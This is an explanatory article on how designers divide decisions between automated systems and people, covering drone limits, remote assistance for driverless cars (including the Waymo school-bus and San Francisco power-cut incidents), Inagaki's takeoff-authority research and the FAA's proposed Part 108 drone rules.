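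The best limit depends on how bad a hard landing is compared with a needless go-around. If it is as bad as 20 needless go-arounds, the designer should choose 900 feet per minute. If it is as bad as 100, perhaps because the aircraft carries passengers, the designer should choose 800. Anyone who chooses 700 is implicitly treating a hard landing as at least 199 times as bad as a needless go-around.

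Counting the risks of real go-arounds would make the strictest limit look worse. Airline crews reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome. At that rate, the 600 extra go-arounds from lowering the limit from 800 to 700 would produce about 60 such outcomes and prevent only three more hard landings.

Rules for human pilots involve the same trade-off. Blajev and Curtis concluded that pilots find the existing criteria for a stable approach unrealistic, and that the criteria may encourage go-arounds when the risk is very low. They proposed revised criteria, to be tested before adoption, and recommended automatic alerts for unstable approaches. A looser limit that crews obey could prevent more accidents than a strict one they ignore 97 percent of the time.

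Moving the limit can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. To reduce both, the software needs to predict better which approaches will end badly. A drone descending at 850 feet per minute at a steady airspeed may need only a normal flare, while one descending at the same rate and losing airspeed may be about to land hard. Software that measures both descent rate and airspeed could let the first drone continue and send the second around.

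## What happens when a driverless car needs a person's help?

A driverless car that needs help usually stops or slows down and sends a question to a remote adviser. The connection adds a fraction of a second, and the adviser needs several more seconds to look at the scene and answer. This is too slow to prevent a collision, so the car's own software has to do that. If hundreds of cars need help at once, the wait can grow from seconds to minutes.

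### Takeover, remote driving and remote assistance

A car's designers can pass a problem to a person in the driver's seat, to a distant driver or to a distant adviser.

| Arrangement | Who steers and brakes | Time scale | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver takeover | The person in the car | Usually several seconds | The car stops by itself |
| Remote driving | The distant person | Every correction waits for a round trip | The car stops |
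| Remote assistance | The car's software | Seconds, or minutes if there is a queue | The car waits or pulls over |

Some cars drive themselves on certain roads while the driver looks away, but the driver must take over when the car requests it. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) gave 26 drivers in a simulator no reason to hurry, and they took about 2 to 26 seconds.

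At 30 mph, a car travels 44 feet per second, so it covers about 120 feet in 2.7 seconds and more than 1,100 feet in 26 seconds.

UN Regulation 157 is an international rule for cars that keep their lane without the driver's attention. After requesting that the driver take over, the car must normally give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before it begins to bring itself to a stop. It may begin sooner if it has a severe fault. The car must also handle an imminent collision itself, because even an average driver would respond too late. A driver who takes the wheel within 10 seconds may still not understand the traffic, just as a pilot who has been monitoring an autopilot needs time to find out what the aircraft is doing.

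Delayed corrections can make a remotely driven car swing from side to side. Remote assistance avoids this because the software keeps control. Motional, a robotaxi company, describes a typical case in which its car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point. The car stops and sends a remote adviser a view of the scene with a proposed plan. The adviser approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The software checks that the way is clear before the car moves.

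A car that waits for a person's answer before moving has a human in the loop for that decision, even though nobody is steering it remotely. If no answer comes, the car needs a safe alternative. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks would then perform a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

### Seven companies and their delays

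In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote operators. His office based *Remote Back Seat Operators* on their replies, most of which were sent in March. The distances below show how far a car travels at 30 mph during each one-way delay.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Distance | Worst one-way latency | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 4–6 ft | 500 ms | 22 ft |
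| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | 7 ft | Not given | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 9 ft | Not given | – |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | 11 ft | Not given | – |
| Motional, car to adviser | 300 ms | 13 ft | Not given | – |
| Motional, adviser to car | 80 ms | 4 ft | Not given | – |
| Zoox | Not given | – | 333 ms | 15 ft |

In the time a signal takes to reach a remote adviser and return, a Waymo going 30 mph would travel 13 feet if the adviser were in the United States and 22 feet if the adviser were in the Philippines. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for this delay.

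These distances matter less if the car is standing still, and Motional says its cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they receive help. The adviser's thinking time is also much longer than the delay on the link. Waymo says the average wait for an answer, including latency in both directions, is "a matter of seconds". If the wait is five seconds, moving every adviser from the Philippines to the United States would shorten it by 4 percent.

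Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The figure is therefore most relevant to Tesla, whose staff sometimes drive its cars remotely, but Tesla did not disclose its latency.

None of the seven companies would say how often people intervene. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 advisers are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, but this reveals little about how often the cars need help. If each request took 20 seconds, 70 advisers working without a break could answer about 2.1 million a week. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so that would be about one answer every two miles. The real rate is probably far lower, but the staffing figure can't confirm that.

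Waymo declined to tell Markey how often its cars request help or how often a person's input changed the car's plan. It argues that a raw count of requests would mislead people, because the software resolves most of them before an adviser answers. That is a fair objection to publishing the count, but it doesn't explain withholding the second figure.

Motional reported that help with getting around unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent. This suggests the software now handles such obstacles better, but it does not show whether the total number of interactions fell.

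### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, to move a stuck car without waiting for someone to reach it. In its reply to Markey, Tesla said that an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

Tesla has reported three crashes in which the remote operator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes the crashes using the company's filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

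| Date | City | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | 8 mph | The operator turned left, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence |
| January 2026 | Austin | 9 mph | The operator hit a temporary barricade at a construction site |
| May 2026 | Houston | 2 mph | The car entered a grassy slope while the operator was helping it out of a dead-end road, and hit a hidden tree stump |

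Latency alone doesn't explain these crashes well. At 9 mph, a car covers about 13 feet per second. A remote driver who noticed the barricade from 30 feet away and took a second to press the brake, over a link with a half-second round trip, could still stop with about 6 feet to spare. The operators more likely noticed the obstacles too late or misjudged the car's path. In Houston, even a driver on board might have missed a hidden stump, but could have felt the slope.

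Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both Austin cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers. The monitors had asked for the remote help but did not prevent either crash.

Tesla's crash reports leave out successful remote interventions, so every intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek points out. Nobody can tell whether three crashes is a high number without knowing how often operators take over.

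Waymo says it has never used remote driving on public roads. It has a tool that lets a specially trained employee move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, employees had used the tool only in training.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Advice can also cause a dangerous action when the software keeps control. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, met a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence:

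1. The Waymo stopped, ahead of any other vehicle.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the opposite direction.
3. The Waymo sent an adviser the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus.
5. The adviser answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

Nobody was hurt. The investigation is still preliminary and does not explain the adviser's answer.

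Markey's office asked whether the adviser lacked a US driving licence or had received an outdated picture. Both seem unlikely, because the adviser was in Michigan, where Waymo's typical latency is 150 milliseconds, and a picture that old would still have shown a stationary bus with its signals on. The adviser may have seen other cars driving past and concluded that the bus was not loading, but that is speculation.

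All seven companies told Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. The software can do this when sensor data conflict with the advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The school bus case was different because the request for help concerned something the software could not determine confidently, so it had no better information for overruling the answer.

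Wrong advice explains only part of the problem with school buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had documented 23 illegal passes by late January. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 to correct the software. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether that correction was adequate, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened afterwards.

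### When many cars need help at once

Reaction time measures how long a person takes after receiving a request. It leaves out the time the request spends waiting for someone to become free. If all the requests arrive together, the time needed to answer them is:

time to clear the queue = number of requests × time per request ÷ number of advisers

Suppose each request takes 20 seconds. One adviser can answer three a minute, so 70 advisers can answer 210. If 1,000 cars send requests at the same moment, the last car waits nearly five minutes. Cutting 200 milliseconds from each round trip would shorten that wait by only about three seconds.

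A queue can also build gradually. If 250 requests arrive every minute and advisers answer 210, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After an hour, 2,400 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait more than 11 minutes for an adviser.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's software can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent an adviser a request for confirmation first. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some answers.

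*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 829 Waymos operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. The car eventually drove on in 96 percent of these cases. In the other 4 percent, about 64 stops, someone may have had to retrieve the car.

If all 829 cars had requested help at once, the 70 advisers in the illustration would have answered them all in about four minutes. Some real delays were ten times as long. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold.

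Several things could explain the difference. A car might send a new request at each dark signal, and a request might take longer than 20 seconds in a traffic jam. Waymo's advisers also serve other cities, and each can answer only the types of request they are certified to handle. The hotline had its own queue. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* adds that the mobile network failed and cars lost contact with Waymo, so extra advisers could not have helped those cars.

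The count of stops also has limits. Waymo cautioned in its filing that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed the help it received. The city said it could not clearly separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. But it identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thought many more had gone unrecorded.

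Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account partly supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and had not adapted them to a citywide power cut with hundreds of cars on the road.

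Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told city supervisors that it had trained more hotline staff and begun to prioritise urgent problems, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). But gridlock has other causes too. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that stalled Waymos disrupted traffic again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026.

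When a driverless car loses its connection to a remote operator, it has an advantage over a drone because it can stop. Stopping protects its passengers from a crash, but a car that stops in the wrong place can keep an ambulance from reaching someone else.

### Why collision avoidance stays on board

On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car had slowed to less than 6 mph when it hit her. According to the NTSB, an adviser in Michigan called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

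If the car braked at 0.8 g, it took about 0.6 seconds to slow from 17 mph to 6. A signal takes about 0.3 seconds to travel to Michigan and back, and a person needs roughly another quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. A remote driver with those reactions would have begun to brake just before the impact, and one who needed a full second to recognise the child would not have braked before it.

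The companies therefore leave emergency braking and steering to the car, so the brakes still work if the connection is lost. Waymo told Markey that its requests for help are not designed for real-time collision avoidance.

Waymo used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy the car had at 6 mph. But the estimate tests only braking, because it starts with the car already doing 17 mph beside a parked SUV. A careful driver who had noticed the school, the crossing guard and the other children might have been going more slowly. NHTSA is investigating the car's behaviour near schools, including its speed.

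### What Waymo's crash figures measure

In its February 2026 letter to Markey, Waymo compared its first 127 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. It reported that its cars were involved in 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. Waymo called this "a tenfold increase in safety", since a 90 percent reduction leaves a tenth as many crashes.

The difference is large and based on a large amount of driving, but Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how well it matched the human drivers to its cars' roads and conditions. The figure also describes the whole service, including its remote advisers, so it cannot show how safe the software would be without them. It counts only crashes that cause serious injury or death, so it would not include the Waymo that passed the school bus or the one that delayed the ambulance.

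### Proposed rules for remote operators

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Senator Markey's office. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices and is preparing legislation.

Congress has made more progress on trucks. In May 2026, a House committee voted 62–2 for a transport bill that includes national rules for driverless commercial vehicles, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*. Remote staff who perform the driving task would need a commercial licence and have to be in the United States or one of its territories. As described in FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, this requirement may not cover staff who only give advice.

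Two other federal efforts concern how the vehicles behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for driverless cars on the road. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to stop the cars from obstructing emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

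States and cities are considering their own rules. After the power cut, California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was drafting standards for remote drivers (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). In Washington, DC, a bill revised in November 2026 would let the city limit remote operators' hours, require them to hold a driving licence and set the number of operators per car (Rogers, *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, 2026).

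Rules on where advisers work and which licences they hold would address some of Markey's concerns, since about half of Waymo's advisers work in the Philippines and need only a local licence. But such rules would probably not have prevented the school-bus error, because the adviser who made it was in the United States. Testing how often advisers answer difficult questions correctly would address that error more directly.

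A minimum number of advisers per car would shorten queues, but a minimum based on an ordinary day could still be far too low in a disaster. Waymo would need about 280 advisers, four times as many as it has on duty, to answer 829 simultaneous requests within a minute if each took 20 seconds.

San Francisco has asked California's regulators to require each company to expand its emergency plan as its fleet grows and to test the plan in exercises with local agencies. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, similarly calls for plans that cover what happens when remote advisers are overwhelmed or communications are lost. One exercise could be to cut the connection to a group of cars and count how many clear the road without remote help.

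## How should designers decide who acts?

Designers should let software act at once when waiting for a person would do more harm, on average, than acting on false alarms. If a needless manoeuvre is dangerous and there is time for a person to check, the software should wait. The better choice can change within seconds, even during a single takeoff. The choice also affects who can fairly be blamed, because a person who had no time to act could not have prevented the harm.

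### Acting at once or waiting

Suppose an alarm goes off and the software can either manoeuvre immediately or do nothing. Four probabilities matter:

- p: the alarm is right
- a: the aircraft crashes if the danger is real and the software acts
- w: the aircraft crashes if the danger is real and the software waits
- f: a needless manoeuvre causes a crash

They give the total risk of each choice:

risk of acting = p × a + (1 − p) × f

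risk of waiting = p × w

The second formula sets the harm from waiting after a false alarm at zero. This is slightly too low, because a crew studying a false alarm gives less attention to the rest of the flight.

The numbers in these two cases are invented:

| | Reliable alarm, safe manoeuvre | Unreliable alarm, dangerous manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm is right (p) | 90% | 20% |
| Crash after acting on a real danger (a) | 5% | 5% |
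| Crash after waiting in a real danger (w) | 60% | 10% |
| Crash after a needless manoeuvre (f) | 1% | 30% |
| **Risk of acting** | **4.6%** | **25%** |
| **Risk of waiting** | **54%** | **2%** |

With the reliable alarm, acting is almost 12 times safer than waiting. With the unreliable one, it is more than 12 times as dangerous.

Acting is the better choice whenever:

p > f ÷ (f + w − a)

The safe manoeuvre is worth making if the alarm has more than a 1.8 percent chance of being right, but the dangerous one is worth making only if that chance is more than 86 percent. By the same reasoning, stopping a hovering drone's motors requires much stronger evidence than pulling up an F-16.

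Designers can make the manoeuvre safer instead of improving the alarm. If a needless manoeuvre in the right-hand column caused a crash 1 percent of the time instead of 30, the risk of acting would be 1.8 percent, slightly lower than the risk of waiting, even though four in five alarms would still be false.

An alarm that seems accurate can still be wrong most of the time if the danger is rare. Suppose a danger occurs on one flight in 10,000, and an alarm detects 99 percent of cases but goes off falsely on one flight in 1,000. In a million flights, it will detect 99 real dangers and give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its alarms will be right.

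The formulas count every crash as equally bad. A designer comparing a crash in a field with one in a crowd would have to multiply the probability of each crash by the harm it would do.

### Giving a person time to check

Waiting before acting on an alarm is more useful if someone uses the time to check it. That person may reject a false alarm, but will respond to a real one later than the software would and will sometimes judge wrongly.

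Suppose the alarm is right half the time and a needless manoeuvre causes a crash 20 percent of the time. A real danger causes a crash 5 percent of the time if the software acts at once, and 60 percent if nobody acts. A person can tell real alarms from false ones 90 percent of the time.

| Who acts | Total crash risk |
|---|---|
| Software, at once | 12.5% |
| Person, if the delay raises the risk in a real danger from 5% to 15% | 10.75% |
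| Person, if the delay raises that risk from 5% to 30% | 17.5% |
| Nobody | 30% |

The person judges equally well in both middle rows. The only difference is that the delay does more harm in one of them, which is enough to make the software the better choice there.

Designers deciding who should act will find it hardest to get data on how often a person judges correctly under pressure. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a well-known list of what people do better, such as improvising and exercising judgement, and what machines do better, such as responding quickly and repeating a task. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) cites the engineer Thomas Sheridan's objection that using such a list requires data for each situation, and that these data mostly do not exist.

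Inagaki, a risk researcher at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, also objects that a list like this assigns each task permanently. A person who does a task well at the start of a shift may do it badly when tired or short of time, so he argues that designers should decide "who does what and when".

### An engine failure during takeoff

Inagaki's main example is an airliner whose engine fails on the runway. The crew knows a decision speed, V1, which depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight and runway length. If the engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. If it fails at or above V1, the pilot should take off with the remaining power and make an emergency landing.

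If an "engine failure" alert sounds during takeoff, the pilot should stop if the aircraft has not reached V1, the decision speed, and continue if it has. The rule is simple, but the pilot may have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide and, if stopping, pull back the throttles.

Delay is more dangerous at high speed. If an aircraft is gaining 4 knots every second and can brake at 0.3 g, a pilot who starts braking one second late at 140 knots needs about 400 feet more runway. At 80 knots, there is normally plenty of runway left even if the pilot brakes a second late.

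Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an engine-failure alert under different divisions of authority. His model assumes that:

- The sensor may give a false alert.
- The pilot may misunderstand the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure. The pilot may also be unable to decide whether the alert is right.
- Wrong and late decisions have costs that depend on the situation.

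From these assumptions, he proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should have it far below V1, and the computer should have it just below V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

At low speed, it is worth waiting for the pilot's judgement because the aircraft can still stop if braking starts a second later. Close to V1, a pilot who hesitates may start braking when there is no longer enough runway. But a computer acting on a false alert could stop a healthy aircraft at high speed, so designers should give it authority to act only if its sensor is reliable enough.

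The proof does not give a speed in knots at which authority should pass to the computer. To set one, an airline or manufacturer would need to know how often the sensor and the pilots are wrong, and how serious each mistake is. Those figures vary between aircraft and runways.

### What the takeoff experiments found

One alternative is to leave the pilot in charge but provide a clearer message. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) found experimentally that a display saying "Go" or "Abort" worked better than one saying "Engine Failure". With "Go" or "Abort", the pilot doesn't have to work out what the alert means at the current speed.

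Automated advice can become wrong while the pilot is reading it. Advice to abort a takeoff may be correct just before V1 and dangerous a moment later. The researchers argued that this could affect pilots' trust in the automation and confidence in themselves, and they tested a display that shows how long the advice remains valid.

Inagaki reports that decisions were more accurate when authority moved between the person and the computer than when only the displays were improved. This supports the model's main result but does not show that an automatic system would reduce accidents on real runways, where the sensors and the consequences of error may differ from those in an experiment.

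Designers already limit what pilots can respond to during takeoff. Inagaki describes aircraft that detect an engine fire but do not ring the fire bell until, for example, they reach 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since V1. The designers judged that an immediate bell would be more likely to distract the crew than help it.

### Five ways to divide the decision

Engineers often describe these choices with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, but five designs cover most of the practical differences. The time budgets below are rough estimates that allow for pilots responding much more slowly to confusing failures than to obvious ones.

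| Design | If the person does nothing | Suitable time budget | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn only | Nothing happens | 20 seconds or more if the response is obvious, and minutes if it is not | The person responds late, wrongly or not at all |
| Act after consent | Nothing happens | 10 seconds or more for a simple question, and minutes for an unfamiliar one | The person approves without checking, or answers too late |
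| Act unless vetoed | The software acts after a countdown | About 5 to 30 seconds | Nobody stops a wrong action in time |
| Act and allow override | The software acts at once | Less than the person's response time | The person cancels a correct action, or fights the software |
| Act without override | The software acts at once | Less than a second, or any length if nobody is able to respond | Nobody can stop an action based on a false reading |

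Designers can have an automated system only warn the crew and leave the response to them. Airliners, for example, carry a system that compares their position with a terrain database. It gives a caution 40 to 60 seconds before a possible collision with the ground and a warning 20 to 30 seconds before, according to *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005). That is long enough for most crews to pull up.

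A prompt response can still be incomplete. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, began to climb as soon as an older type of terrain warning sounded. But they forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended to descend, and the aircraft hit the ground. Inagaki argues that the crash could have been avoided if software had retracted the brakes when the pilots applied full thrust, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting both at once. The software would only have completed a decision the crew had already made.

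A system that **acts only after consent** keeps a human in the loop, but this is little protection if the person misunderstands what they are approving. In 1992, the pilots of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at 150 knots is less than 900 feet per minute. They had not selected the right mode, so the autopilot descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead. The crew did not notice before the aircraft hit a mountain.

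A display of the path the aircraft was about to fly would have given the pilots a better chance of seeing the mistake. A second button to confirm their choice would probably not have helped, because they were already sure of it.

If a person doesn't respond, software that needs consent does nothing, while software that acts unless vetoed goes ahead. Designers should therefore first ask which outcome is safer if the person is unconscious, busy or out of contact.

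A countdown also has to allow for the communication delay. If a satellite link adds one second in each direction and the remote pilot responds in 4.1 seconds, the average for a surprise stall, a veto takes 6.1 seconds to reach the aircraft. A five-second countdown would end before the veto arrived.

Inagaki describes a computer simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant, in which the operators were also simulated. It compared software that needs the operator's consent, software that the operator can veto, and software that acts first and informs the operator afterwards. The veto design had the shortest expected completion time, while the design that acts first gave the operator the lowest workload.

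If automation acts but lets a person override it, that person must know how to do so. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected a go-around and then tried to continue the landing. He pushed the nose down without properly cancelling the go-around, while the autopilot moved the stabiliser to raise it. They opposed each other with increasing force until the aircraft stalled and crashed. Software could avoid this conflict by disconnecting the autopilot when a pilot pushes firmly against it, as long as it clearly announces the disconnection.

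Taking over from software can be dangerous if it has been masking a problem. An engine failed on a Boeing 747 at 41,000 feet near San Francisco in 1985, and the autopilot lowered the left wing to counter the resulting swing. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled right and dived to 9,500 feet before he recovered. A display showing how much the autopilot was correcting could have warned him that the aircraft would roll when he took over.

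Letting the system act without override makes sense when an interruption would be more dangerous than the action itself. The F-16, for example, has a system that briefly locks the controls to prevent a mid-air collision. This design requires the strongest evidence, because nobody can correct a false alarm.

### Who decides when to switch?

A system that can pass control between a person and a machine needs a rule for who starts the transfer. William Rouse, an early researcher in this area, pointed out that people most need help when they have little attention left to ask for it. If they had time to instruct and monitor an assistant, they could probably do the task themselves.

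The experiments that Inagaki reviews partly support this. In one, tired people were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to use it. In another, leaving the choice to people seemed less beneficial when their workload could change suddenly. But in a third, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to start the automation. These laboratory results suggest that a computer should start the transfer mainly in sudden emergencies.

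When researchers switched a tracking task between a person and a computer every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, very short cycles disrupted performance. Speed during takeoff is a convenient trigger for switching control because it passes V1 only once. Software that relies on a measure such as heart rate, which can cross its threshold repeatedly, should wait for a clear and lasting change before handing control back.

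### One person supervising many drones

A supervisor of several drones may have to notice which one needs help before deciding what to do. Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested this with ten certified drone pilots, who each supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire (*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*).

The pilots flew four trials of about 15 minutes each. In half of them, one drone's battery drained unusually fast, and in the others, worsening visibility affected all four drones. The pilots could respond with preset commands that sent drones home, landed them at chosen sites or gave one drone's route to another. In two of the trials, a software assistant also displayed a risk score and recommended a command.

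The pilots rated their workload as low in every condition. They rated their understanding of the situation at about 27 out of 46 on average, with individual scores from 15 to 41. The assistant made no significant difference to workload, understanding or trust. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

The results show that one trained person can supervise four highly automated drones for a short time without feeling overloaded. They are weaker evidence about how that person would cope with a long shift or several unrelated failures. Even when visibility worsened for every drone, the pilot could land them all with one command, whereas four different faults would have required four separate decisions.

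Suppose one person supervises several drones, and each drone needs one minute of attention per hour, at random times. With four drones, the supervisor is busy about 7 percent of the time. With 20, it's a third of the time, so about one new problem in three has to wait. If the supervisor has only five seconds to respond, most of the problems that wait will become accidents unless the drone can deal with them itself.

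Designers can assign more drones to each person only if each drone can respond safely when that person doesn't answer. They also need to test supervisors on the worst few minutes, since the average workload may be low. Wisk, which is developing self-flying air taxis, reports in *Creating a New Role in Aviation* that it has tested how one supervisor handles air traffic instructions for several aircraft. It has not published the findings, so outsiders cannot tell how many aircraft each supervisor could manage.

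### Responsibility without control

Giving software more authority may leave a person responsible for actions they could not stop. Critics call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the company and the designers who decided how little time the operator would have to respond.

Amy Pritchett, who argued that responsible people need hands-on awareness, describes the same problem in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*. Designers give software freedom to act but expect supervisors to detect subtle faults and take over instantly, often in situations they rarely practise. She notes that people are poor monitors, a weakness that a National Research Council report had described by 1951.

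Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, argue that whether a person should have final authority depends on the context, and they use probability theory to defend letting a machine take over in some circumstances. A common objection is that a person must keep final authority because computers fail. Inagaki accepts that computers can fail, but final authority is useful only if the person can exercise it. If designers accept Inagaki and Sheridan's argument, they should also accept responsibility for what the machine does while it has authority.

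Operators still make some decisions with time to think. They may choose the weather limits, load the lost-link route or decide whether to keep flying after another drone of the same type has crashed. It is reasonable to hold them responsible for those decisions, even if they could not have prevented a crash once the drone's motors stopped.

Pritchett proposes software that detects when it is reaching its limits and signals that it needs help. This would give supervisors more time if the software detected the problem early. It would not help with a fault the software cannot detect, such as a wrong altimeter reading that it treats as correct.

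A manufacturer can test whether operators are able to control what they are held responsible for. For each emergency, it can calculate how long an operator has to respond, then present ordinary operators with that failure without warning. If only one in ten responds correctly in time, the manufacturer should not count the operator as a safeguard, and an investigator should not treat operators who fail to do so as careless.

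### The proposed American drone rules

The FAA's proposed Part 108, published on 7 August 2025, would turn many of these choices into law for drones flying beyond their operator's sight. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the agency has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, which a White House office has been reviewing since 10 July. The Department of Transportation's chief of staff, Pete Meachum, has said the final rule will closely resemble the proposal, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

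The FAA's proposal covers drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds and flying no higher than 400 feet. The agency's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two main jobs. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and a flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, and the FAA would decide case by case whether an operator could fly several drones at once.

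The flight coordinator would be on the loop, with limited control. According to the proposal, as quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), coordinators could use buttons or a touchscreen to change speed, altitude or heading, but could not steer with a joystick. A drone would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions required one. Otherwise, with the FAA's approval, it could fly with nobody monitoring it.

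The FAA received more than 3,000 comments on its proposed Part 108 rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight. Some operators objected that removing manual control would eliminate the human backup and ground existing services that rely on skilled pilots, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025).

A joystick would add little protection against a sudden failure, because a drone falling from 400 feet reaches the ground in about five seconds. It might help more with slower faults. A command to change altitude passes through the drone's software, so it may not work if a faulty sensor gives the software the wrong altitude. A skilled pilot with a camera picture and direct control might be able to fly without that sensor. Regulators could require an independent way to stop or land the drone without requiring every operator to fly by hand.

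The proposal also moves responsibility from individual pilots to the organisations that operate the drones. This partly answers the scapegoat objection, because a company, unlike a flight coordinator, can change its software, staffing and training. But the proposal, as quoted by DroneXL, makes the operations supervisor "directly responsible" for all of the operator's drones. In a large company, the supervisor might answer for hundreds of flights without watching any of them. The FAA would need to judge supervisors on how they ran the operation rather than on whether they could have stopped a particular crash.

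### Who has to get out of the way?

Part 108 would also determine who acts when a drone and a crewed aircraft are on course to collide. Drones would give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position by radio. In some areas away from airports, a crewed aircraft that did not broadcast its position would have to give way to the drone.

That pilot might not have time to do so. If a helicopter at 100 knots meets a drone flying towards it at 50, the gap between them shrinks by about 250 feet per second. Pilots who have to spot other aircraft by eye take 10 to 12.5 seconds to respond, so the helicopter pilot would need to see the drone from about half a mile away. Many drones would be too small to see at that distance.

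The proposal would also bar drones from broadcasting on the system that many crewed aircraft use to detect one another. Pilot groups told the FAA that this would leave crewed aircraft unable to detect the drones. Pilots would then be responsible for avoiding drones that they could not reliably see, either by eye or on their instruments. The FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026.

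### The European approach

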